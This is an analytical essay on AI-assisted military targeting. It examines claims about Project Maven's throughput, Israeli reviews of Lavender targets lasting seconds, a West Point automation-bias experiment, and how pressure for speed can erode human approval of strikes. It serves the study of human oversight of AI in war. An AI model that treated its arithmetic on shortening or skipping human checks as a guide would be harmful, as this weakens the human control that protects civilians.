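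Probasco did not publish the performance measure that the corps had matched. The comparison may also be uneven, because MITRE's model of an entire air operations center had only 421 staff, so the 2,000 probably included many people whose work the exercise did not reproduce. Practice targets also don't hide among civilians or move away when they hear a drone.

Later accounts made the result sound stronger. In Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), says the small team had matched and even exceeded the 2003 cell. Chad Wahlquist of Palantir goes further in Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, describing 2,000 intelligence officers as the normal number for such work and 20 as the number now. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is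 Human in Judgment?*, cite Probasco but write that the corps cut targeting time by a factor of 100, which in Probasco's comparison is the ratio of 2,000 people to 20.

The figure of 1,000 targets an hour is a goal. Probasco wrote that Army leaders hoped Maven would let units make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. A unit that rejected 950 targets and attacked 50 would meet the goal. Whitworth also described the figure as an Army goal. If all 20 people in the cell divided the decisions equally, they would have an average of 72 seconds for each one.

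During the war in Ukraine, the corps used Maven to help it pass possible targets to the Ukrainians, 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day, according to Kraus. The busiest day averaged one every 5.4 minutes. A unit that made 1,000 decisions an hour for a whole day would make about 90 times as many, though the comparison is loose because the 267 presumably leave out everything the Americans looked at and rejected.

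### From 743 minutes to less than one

In the first of these exercises, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite imagery, and the system sent the data to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. Passing the target digitally took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. MeriTalk dates the exercise to December 2020 and reports that less than four years later, the corps could pass a target in under a minute.

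Neither account defines when the pass starts and ends. It seems to cover the handover from the people who found the tank to the people who fired at it. If so, most of the gain could come from better connections between computers, and little from image recognition. Twelve hours is also a poor baseline for ordinary operations, because the corps was trying the handover for the first time.

If everything else in the strike takes an hour, cutting the handover from 743 minutes to one reduces the total from 803 minutes to 61, about a thirteenfold speedup. Further work on the handover could save at most one more minute.

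Colonel Joe O'Callaghan led the corps's work on AI targeting. In October 2021 he said that using AI to identify targets in a simulated fight and work out how to attack them had cut decision-making from as much as five hours to one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2025 Whitworth said that one unit's targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes in a recent exercise.

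Whitworth's claim is the most useful of the three because it covers most of the kill chain, but he did not give the number of minutes. Exercises can also make approval look faster than it is in war. If the person with engagement authority is in the room and expects the request, the log will record almost none of the waiting that slowed strikes in Afghanistan.

### Eighty targets an hour

Writers often cite an estimate that Maven lets an officer handle 80 targets an hour instead of 30. It comes from a February 2024 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson. Her source was a senior targeting officer estimating his own pace, so the figures may not have been measured.

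The estimate measures one officer's throughput. If he works without a break and takes one target at a time, his time per target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds. He could still look at each target as carefully as before. Suppose that without Maven he spends 90 of the 120 seconds opening files and finding the right image, and 30 seconds looking at it. If Maven brings up the image at once, he could look at it for all 45 seconds and still finish 80 targets an hour.

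He could also spend those seconds approving whatever the software proposes. Kraus quotes an officer from Manson's book, apparently the same one, who described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." How much that matters depends on what he was accepting, since forty-five seconds is probably enough to confirm that a box on a satellite image contains a tank, but it is not enough to find out whether a building that was once a barracks is still one.

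According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says the process behind commanders' decisions now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. She bases this on years of interviews with people who use Maven. Measuring the loss of scrutiny would require records of what officers checked before and after they got the software.

### A thousand a day, then five thousand

The largest published numbers come from an unnamed NGA official. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, reports the official's claims that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding language models to Maven then raised it to 5,000.

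These claims describe the throughput US forces could achieve, not what they achieved. Other accounts have changed the wording, with GZERO Media writing that the system could "process" 1,000 and then 5,000 targets a day. CSIS describes a tenfold and then a fivefold increase in "targeting speed", but more targets a day does not mean that any single target goes through faster.

The figure of 5,000 targets a day is more plausible as the number processed than as the number hit. A language model can help write that many target files, but it can't supply the aircraft or bombs needed for the strikes. At one weapon per target, striking 5,000 targets a day would use 25,000 weapons in five days, which is the entire stock of long-distance weapons that, according to Benitez, the US Air Force was building up in 2017. It would also take 625 aircraft, if each flew twice a day and attacked four targets per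 flight.

The starting point of fewer than 100 is also hard to interpret. In 2003, long before Maven, the cell for urgent targets alone worked on about 167 a day. Staff nominated about 30,000 targets during the invasion, or roughly 1,000 a day if spread over a month. The air forces did not strike all of those, but even a quarter would have been 250 a day. The official may have meant a single headquarters, or only targets that analysts found in imagery. The tenfold increase could be accurate for one of those but not for the US military as a whole.

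### The first day against Iran

CSIS writes that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, ten times what was possible before Maven existed. The tenfold comparison appears to rest on the official's figure of fewer than 100, so it has the same problem.

How much Maven contributed depends partly on how many of the targets were ready before the war. The Pentagon has not released that number, but it was probably large. Former officials told Albergotti that the United States had compiled its list of Iranian targets over decades. According to Defense One (2026), planners turn a target database into a war plan, which the operations staff use to write air tasking orders. Work on an order normally starts three days before it takes effect, and the United States and Israel knew in advance when they would attack.

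Manson told Bateman that many targets in the campaign would be on the move and that some may not have been chosen in advance. That is consistent with a long prepared list, since a force can bomb known headquarters while it hunts for mobile launchers. The report that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day also doesn't settle whether they were chosen in advance, because a language model that ranks sites already in a database is suggesting targets too.

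The pace of the campaign is some indirect evidence. The Pentagon reported about 6,000 targets after 13 days in its fact sheet, and Bateman and Manson discussed a new total of 7,800 in an interview published on 27 March.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | more than 1,000 |
| Next 12 days | about 5,000 | about 420 |
| Next 15 days at most | about 1,800 | at least 120 |

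Manson recalled that the total reached 6,000 within ten days, not 13, but on either timeline the number of strikes per day fell by more than half after the first day and then fell again. There is no reason to think the software got slower. The decline would make sense if US forces first attacked a prepared list and then had to look for new targets. They could also have run short of aircraft or weapons, or commanders could have decided to slow down. If any of these explanations is right, the number of targets Maven could process was not what limited the strikes after the first day.

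Striking 1,000 targets in a day also takes a large force. If each aircraft struck eight targets, it would take 125 aircraft, or fewer if ships fired some of the weapons. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a June 2026 court declaration that a version of the language model Grok, used through Maven, had helped US forces send more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours.

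That is about one munition per target, which makes sense only with accurate guided weapons. If each target had needed ten unguided bombs, the same aircraft could have attacked only a tenth as many targets, however fast the staff worked. The Pentagon has not published how much of the increase over earlier wars came from software, guided weapons, the number of aircraft and years of planning, so crediting AI with all of it overstates AI's effect by an unknown amount.

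### How many minutes per target?

A day has 86,400 seconds, so one person who reviewed 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty people working without a pause would have 28.8 minutes each. The same division gives the time available at the other advertised rates:

| People reviewing at any moment | 1,000 a day | 5,000 a day | 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 17 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
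| 20 | 28.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes | 72 seconds |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 28.8 minutes | 6 minutes |

The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets, so nobody outside the US military knows whether any of these figures describes the first day against Iran. Counting everyone with access to the Maven software doesn't help. More than 100,000 people used it by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), but it has many uses besides targeting, and few of those people can have had any say in a strike.

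The 24 hours are also a questionable starting point, because they cover only the period when the weapons hit, and the review of a prepared target may have begun months earlier. If 20 people had worked eight hours a day for 30 days before the war, they could have spent 4.8 person-hours on each of 1,000 targets. But even a careful review in January would miss a family that moved into the building in February.

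An average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. Twenty people have 480 hours of working time in a day. If they have 1,000 targets to review, they could sensibly spend five minutes on each of 900 isolated radars and launchers, which would take 75 hours and leave about four hours for each of the other 100 targets. If they spent 28.8 minutes on every target instead, the average would be the same, but they would have far less time for the difficult cases.

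Different people can also review a target at the same time. An analyst can check the identification while a colleague estimates the collateral damage and a lawyer reads the file, so one target might get a total of 90 minutes of review in half an hour. But an air base may count as one target even though it has 20 aim points, each near different buildings.

Approving targets need not slow down a campaign of this size. At the rates in Manson's 2024 article, one officer could sign off on 1,000 targets in 12.5 hours with Maven, or in 33 hours without it. Two officers without Maven could have split the first day's targets and approved them all in under 17 hours. If the staff needed Maven to reach 1,000, they probably needed it more for preparing the target files than for approving them.

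Defense One infers from the school strike at Minab that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the targets. That may be true, but the strike is weak evidence for it, because the military had mislabeled the school in its records for years. A better test would compare how often reviewers rejected proposed targets before and after the pace increased. If rejections became rare while the quality of the proposals stayed the same, the reviewers had probably stopped looking closely.

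### Gospel and Lavender

First-hand accounts from Israel's war in Gaza describe how long people spent reviewing targets that software had proposed. The army has used one system, the Gospel, to recommend buildings and equipment for attack. Another, Lavender, lists tens of thousands of Palestinian men whom it links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

The output figure usually attributed to the Gospel comes from Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023. In an interview with the news site Ynet that year, Kochavi said the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that with its new AI-supported targeting unit, the army produced 100 in one day during the 2021 war and attacked half of them.

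Scaled up to a year, that is a 730-fold increase. But it compares ordinary years with an 11-day war, when the army presumably had many more analysts and sensors working on Gaza. The air force had run out of targets in earlier wars, so producing more of them led directly to more strikes. This differs from Iran, where the US military had spent decades building its target list.

The account of 20-second reviews comes from interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, which the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, even though the army's own check had found that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

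At that speed, 20 officers could review all 37,000 people in a little over ten hours each, or about 206 hours in total. At half an hour per person, they would need almost four months of eight-hour days. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people should not have been on the list. Checking that each target was a man would remove only the women among those 3,700.

The number of targets does not fully explain such short reviews, though. One officer told the reporters that he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. At that rate, sixty targets take 20 minutes. Unless he had much other work, he could have spent several times as long on each one. He may have been brief because he trusted the list or because his superiors did not expect more.

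The Israeli military rejected the account, saying it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

In a footnote citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues also write that reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required. This explanation is partly compatible with the officers' account. If commanders accept a 10 percent error rate for junior militants, an officer has little reason to spend half an hour on each name. Operators can also spend only 20 seconds on a decision even if they are allowed longer.

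The army's description of its rules does not show what its officers did, either. Time-stamped records of the reviews could, but the army has not released any. The estimate of 20 seconds covers only one check. Somebody still had to locate the man, choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians the strike would kill.

### Would a hurried reviewer notice a mistake?

A short review is useful if the reviewer catches the software's errors. Automation bias, or too much trust in the software, makes that less likely. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point for this bias. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger with some university education. This group came from a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries and had taken the same test in 2022.

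Participants had to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, they had either ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten more planes, with part of the picture obscured. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which they could follow or ignore. The researchers said it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

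Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by counting the trials in which someone switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. They used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the plane to work out the right answer. Cadets made this mistake in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9 percent).

Those percentages understate how common the bias was because they include many trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and skill in the practice rounds, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets still did better, by a margin unlikely to arise by chance.

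The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust of the AI a much bigger problem than excessive trust. This result is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The study reports 516 cases, nearly all of those rounds, so they seem to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected the AI's advice.

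People sometimes reject correct advice from software, with terrible results, and a rule that reviewers should distrust the software would not prevent this. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested. Whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference. Trusting such a description is sensible if it is accurate, but an exaggerated claim about a system's accuracy could mislead people who are otherwise good at resisting bad advice.

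Several features of the experiment limit what it can show about targeting. The cadets were students who volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and nobody died if they were wrong. They took the test three years after the public did, by which time many people had gained experience with chatbots. Cadets also got 77 percent of the practice planes right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing, so the public had more reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for this gap in accuracy, but they cannot tell whether West Point's training made the cadets more careful or whether the academy attracts people who already were.

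The experiment is also only a partial test of time pressure. Everyone had ten seconds or less to identify each plane, and Kahn and colleagues do not report how the error rate would change with a minute or an hour. The time limit applied to the first look, before the advice arrived. Participants gave their own answer first, so they could compare it with the AI's. An analyst using Maven normally sees the software's yellow box before forming an opinion, which may make it easier to accept a mistake. The researchers also did not test whether people overlook targets or civilians that the software has failed to mark.

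Earlier studies give another reason not to apply the cadets' error rate to a working headquarters. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In the plane experiment, the advice was wrong about half the time, so the participants had good reason to stay alert.

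Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them are wrong, and reviewers accept 8 percent of the wrong ones. Eight mistakes get through. If better software cuts the number of wrong targets to 20, but reviewers now trust it so much that they accept half of those, ten mistakes get through, two more than before, even though the software makes one-fifth as many errors.

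## Whether faster detection creates pressure to drop human checks

If AI speeds up the early steps of the kill chain, human approval may become the slowest step, and targets may escape because of the delay. The fear that AI will push people out of targeting assumes that armed forces would then weaken human checks, but commanders could also add reviewers, clear some targets in advance, send fewer cases forward or accept the delay.

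### When a check costs something

Software can label an object in a second, but only after a sensor has recorded it. The early steps speed up most when sensors record more than people can review, and least when the enemy hides well.

Whether human checks set the pace once detection is faster depends on the campaign. In the invented one-hour strike, approval took 20 of the 42 minutes left after detection became ten times faster, and half of the approval time was waiting. It is less clear whether human checks set the pace in the war against Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, but Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, put the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. Slow approval of new targets could explain the drop, but so could a shortage of targets, aircraft or weapons, and the Pentagon has published nothing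 that shows which it was.

The military disadvantage of a delay depends on how long the target stays open to attack. This example assumes that a check takes ten minutes and that launchers, command posts and buildings become unavailable as targets at random, after the average times shown. It also assumes that the cruise missile flies at the speed of a Tomahawk.

| Target | Time available | Share lost to a ten-minute check |
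|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile first seen 30 kilometers away | 2 minutes | All |
| Mobile launcher | 1 hour on average | 15% |
| Command post that moves | 1 day on average | 0.7% |
| Building | 10 years on average | Less than 0.001% |

An incoming missile doesn't leave time for a ten-minute human review. Summers points out that automated air defenses already complete such engagements without a person, within limits that people set beforehand. They usually shoot down missiles, so a mistake often wastes only an interceptor, but it can kill passengers if airliners share the airspace.

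Checking reported missile launchers can spare ordinary trucks, but it also gives real launchers time to escape. Suppose software reports 100 launchers, ten of which are ordinary trucks. A ten-minute check catches six of those ten mistakes, but about 14 of the 90 real launchers get away in the meantime. A commander who expects each of those 14 to fire at a city or a barracks has a serious reason to skip the check. In 1991 a single Scud killed 28 American soldiers in their quarters in Saudi Arabia, though the coalition then had trouble finding launchers rather than approving strikes.

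The same check on 100 buildings catches the same six mistakes, and practically no target escapes. The only drawback is about 17 hours of work, which staff can do days before the strike. Buildings become urgent mainly when the real target is a person inside, as in Baghdad in 2003 and perhaps at Minab.

Competition can increase the pressure to drop checks. Suppose two rocket batteries detect each other at the same moment and each needs ten minutes on average to fire, with memoryless delays. Each has an even chance of firing first. If one side shortens its checks by two minutes, its chance rises to 56 percent. If the enemy does the same, the chances are even again, but both sides now check less. Neither can restore the two minutes alone without becoming more likely to fire second. This is the critics' strongest case, but it applies to duels and not to an air force working through a list of bridges.

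### What commanders can do about a queue

In the queueing example, software raised the flow of requests from three an hour to five, and the average time for approval rose from 20 minutes to an hour. Several remedies bring it back to 20 minutes or less:

| Response | Average approval time, with wait | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the delay | 60 minutes | More launchers escape |
| Add a second approver | 12 minutes | At least two more officers for round-the-clock cover |
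| Clear two cases in five before they arise | 20 minutes for the others | The advance decision may be out of date |
| Send forward only the three best cases an hour | 20 minutes | Two possible targets an hour get no decision |
| Cut each review from 10 minutes to 7.5 | 20 minutes | Less scrutiny of every case |

A commander with enough qualified officers does not need to weaken human checks when detection gets faster. General Tommy Franks's matrix for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, combined delegation with advance clearance.

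The table also partly supports the critics, because officers can cut two and a half minutes from each review without the people, training or permission needed to add an approver. Nobody has to order the cut, and a tired officer may make it without noticing. If checks erode this way, no policy document will record the change, and an official can still truthfully say that a human approved every strike.

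Armed forces probably find limiting the flow the hardest remedy to accept, because it leaves unexamined some possible targets that the software has already found. But it needn't reduce the number of useful strikes. If the two cases discarded each hour are the ones the software scored lowest, many of them would have turned out to be timber lorries rather than military targets.

### Abolishing a check and other ways to change it

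People who say that AI will remove humans from the kill chain may have any of several changes in mind:

| Change | What happens with the launcher | What may get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the check | Software detects the launcher and fires | Any human judgment about the strike |
| Delegate it | A colonel decides instead of a general | Knowledge of diplomacy or secret intelligence |
| Shorten it | The approver studies the file for five minutes, not ten | The second look at the courtyard |
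| Approve in batches | One signature covers 20 launchers | Attention to the one that is a lorry |
| Move it to before launch | A commander clears all launchers in an area for a day | Whatever changes after the decision |

Delegating a check or moving it earlier doesn't have to weaken it, as long as the person who decides has the evidence and somebody looks again before firing.

Approving requests in batches saves labor but does not always save time. If five requests arrive each hour and the approver waits for ten before starting, the average request waits 54 minutes for its batch to fill. If the approver then reviews all ten files in half an hour, each hour of requests takes 15 minutes of work instead of 50. The delay is acceptable for a list of buildings, but it would let most launchers escape unless a commander approved the whole class beforehand.

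An army can also keep the approval step but take away what the approver relies on. The lawyer may be new and nervous, the software may never have been tested in cloudy weather, and the specialist in civilian harm may have left. A required approval can also involve little scrutiny, as in the 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described for Lavender.

When time is short, policy judgments are easier to drop than legal ones. Summers writes that in British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a village against the troops who depend on it for information. No fixed rule settles whether to strike in such cases, so software can't easily answer the question, and a hurried staff can skip it without breaking any law. Pede and Hayden argue in "The Eighteenth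 Gap" that they would accept fewer policy limits in a large war. Summers also thinks Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but wants them to redesign it and governments to agree now on which judgments stay with people.

The type of system also matters. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one military use of AI often doesn't apply to another. When a drone flies its last 500 meters alone, the pilot who chose the target can't reverse that choice. An officer reading a program's ranked list of 1,000 sites can reject any of them but may not have time to find out which ones are wrong.

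### American policy in 2025: lawyers, rules and civilian harm

Most of the changes that critics cite do not appear to result from AI's speed driving the United States to weaken its checks. Officials did not give speed as the reason for these changes, and they made them before AI had sped up the work.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. Protect Democracy found no stated cause in the dismissals, but Hegseth told Fox News within days that military lawyers should not be "roadblocks". His objection to military lawyers predates Maven. In his 2024 book, *The War on Warriors*, he described telling soldiers in Iraq in 2005 to ignore a military lawyer's guidance on when they could shoot.

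That same month, CBS News reported that Hegseth had relaxed limits on airstrikes and special-operations raids outside conventional battlefields. The change gave commanders more power to authorize attacks and widened the range of people they could target. It largely restored the policy of President Trump's first term, when image recognition was only beginning to reach the troops.

In March 2025, newspapers reported that the Pentagon was moving to close its office for reducing civilian harm and a related center that trained and advised commanders. They linked the plan to Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality". That September, Hegseth told generals and admirals that US forces would no longer fight under "stupid rules of engagement", citing lethality and trust in the troops.

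US strikes on boats that the administration says carry drugs began the same month. Amnesty International USA's *Recommendations for FY27 National Defense Authorization Act NDAA Markup* (2026) calls the strikes unlawful extrajudicial killings. Its objection concerns whether the people aboard are lawful targets at all, which does not depend on the speed of the kill chain.

AI speed was not the publicly stated reason for any of these changes. Officials don't always give their real reasons, but the timing also makes AI speed an unlikely one, since all of the changes came before Hegseth issued an AI strategy. The more likely motive is a long-held belief that lawyers and rules had restricted soldiers too much.

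Staffing cuts can produce the pressure attributed to AI in the four-premise argument. When a headquarters loses reviewers just as its software starts finding more targets, each remaining reviewer has more to check. Officials who reviewed the Minab strike for the Pentagon reportedly blamed staffing cuts.

American policy has not moved in one direction only, since the Air Force's new doctrine of May 2026 added requirements on mitigating civilian harm.

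### The AI strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, openly gave speed as the reason in the strategy it issued on 9 January. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but did not define alignment.

The checks Hegseth wanted to remove are mostly checks on software. His list of "blockers" covers data sharing, security authorizations, testing and certification, contracting, hiring, and any other policies that slow experimentation and fielding. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements not set by statute. New commercial models should reach troops within 30 days of public release. Hegseth did not list legal advice, positive identification, damage estimates or engagement authority among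 the blockers, and he did not order anyone to approve strikes faster.

The strategy therefore does not order the military to drop human approval. But less testing before fielding leaves more faults for the people reviewing a strike to catch. In the Air Force's 2025 experiment, software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. If a tester finds that fault before the software is fielded, it has to be fixed only once. Otherwise, every officer on every shift has to notice it while a launcher is about to leave.

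One of the strategy's seven lead projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth ordered officials to measure how quickly projects deploy software, how long operational cycles take, how much people use the tools and how the tools affect missions. The strategy has no measure of wrong targets or of time left for review. Staff who know this could reasonably conclude that their superiors care more about speed than about avoiding mistakes.

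Kane and Chaudhry support much of this. They think many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago, but they criticize the Pentagon for not building replacements. On 1 May the department increased the number of approved suppliers of advanced models on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation, staff or legal capacity. It also missed its July deadline for showing first results from the lead projects. They argue that a tool nobody has tested properly may go unused because operators learn not to trust it.

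### Trump's June memorandum and Directive 3000.09

President Trump gave a similar reason on 5 June in *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a White House memorandum to the security agencies. He wrote that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and ordered agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The memorandum also describes precise operations that minimize harm to civilians as a benefit of AI, calls for systems that are reliable and controllable, and requires testing. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it makes no office responsible for this assurance work and directs no money to it.

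The memorandum makes commanders accountable, but in a passage about free speech, privacy, surveillance and other civil liberties of Americans. It does not require a person to approve each strike. Trump also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to estimate collateral damage without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. This is the clearest case of a rule about checks on strikes being dropped for the sake of faster AI, though the stated aim was to adopt software sooner, not to speed up individual strikes. Trump ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, which could restore the rule or leave it out.

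He also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon last revised it in 2023.

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), though people often describe it as requiring a human in the loop. A commander who clears an area before launch might satisfy the requirement. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires senior officials to review most weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, before development and again before fielding.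 It exempts certain supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, so it already allows for the cases in which the delay from a human check would be most dangerous.

The directive applies to weapons. Its main rules don't cover Maven, which proposes targets but leaves the attack to people, even though an error in its target list can be as deadly as one made by a drone. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes going further and treating the AI-enabled kill chain itself as a weapon system.

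In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would write the existing directive into law. Small Wars Journal reports that this would effectively override Trump's order by blocking the elimination of human involvement, but that probably overstates what the directive does. The amendment would stop the Pentagon from weakening the text on its own, but it would also preserve the word "appropriate". Tan (2026) also writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

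A separate bipartisan bill would put human oversight into federal law. One of its backers, Representative Don Beyer, said no machine should have the power to decide to kill a person on its own. The advocacy group ARI (2026) told both armed services committees that current federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from choosing and killing a human target without real human control.

The Pentagon is building an organization for autonomous weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo of 30 November sets October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command could still keep people involved in decisions, but its officers will have a professional interest in showing what autonomy can do.

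### Anthropic's refusal

The most public dispute about human control began over contract wording. Anthropic had allowed the Pentagon to use Claude on secret networks, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Hegseth's January strategy called for models with no usage limits beyond those set by law and ordered the Pentagon to add the phrase "any lawful use" to AI contracts within 180 days.

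Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded acceptance within three days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion. Amodei refused, and Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from defense work. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, but required it to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

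Anthropic's limits did not prevent the use of Claude in Maven, where people formally made the decisions. The company objected to a weapon that would choose and attack targets on its own. The Pentagon's demand shows that it wanted no supplier to be able to rule out such a weapon, but not that it planned to build one with Claude. The Pentagon did not give the need for a faster kill chain as its main reason for the demand.

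The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company may refuse the military's business but can't expect to become part of the military's systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. That is a reasonable worry for a commander whose software might stop working during a war. It is a much weaker defense of the punishment, because the Pentagon could have bought from another company.

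Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In California, a federal judge found in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. The government had also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. The judge called the supporting record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

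A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work.

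On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are weak support for a forecast unless we also know how many similar requests the court turned down.

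Neither court had to decide whether a machine should be allowed to select targets alone. If "any lawful use" becomes the standard term, suppliers will no longer add their own limits by contract, and limits will have to come from the law of war, Congress and the Pentagon's directive.

### Promises and forecasts about who decides

On 11 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement that CSET quotes. General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps while it was developing Maven, has predicted that the whole process will be automated.

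Cooper's promise and Donahue's forecast can be partly reconciled. Software might find the launcher, gather the evidence, choose the missile and draft the request, leaving an officer to press a button. Nearly everything would then be automated, but a human would still make the final decision. Cooper's promise guarantees that decision, but it doesn't guarantee the officer a minimum time to make it, independent evidence, or superiors who will accept a refusal. It also can't bind Cooper's successors. Donahue's forecast doesn't order anyone's removal, and generals have often forecast more change than armies went on to make.

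At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reported. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from what appears to be the same hearing, including specialists from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, and Joe Chapa, a researcher in applied ethics. The commission, a House body, holds hearings but can't write laws. Its record includes a New York Times report from August about a drone, guided entirely by AI, that killed three Ukrainians.

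Defenders reply that people are still in charge. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was confident that a human is in the loop during strikes. CSIS's explainer on Maven says the system can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigor or the quality of judgment. Lee's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reports that Hegseth told senators in the spring that the United States has to stay ahead and named "targeting cycles" among the areas where AI gives an advantage.

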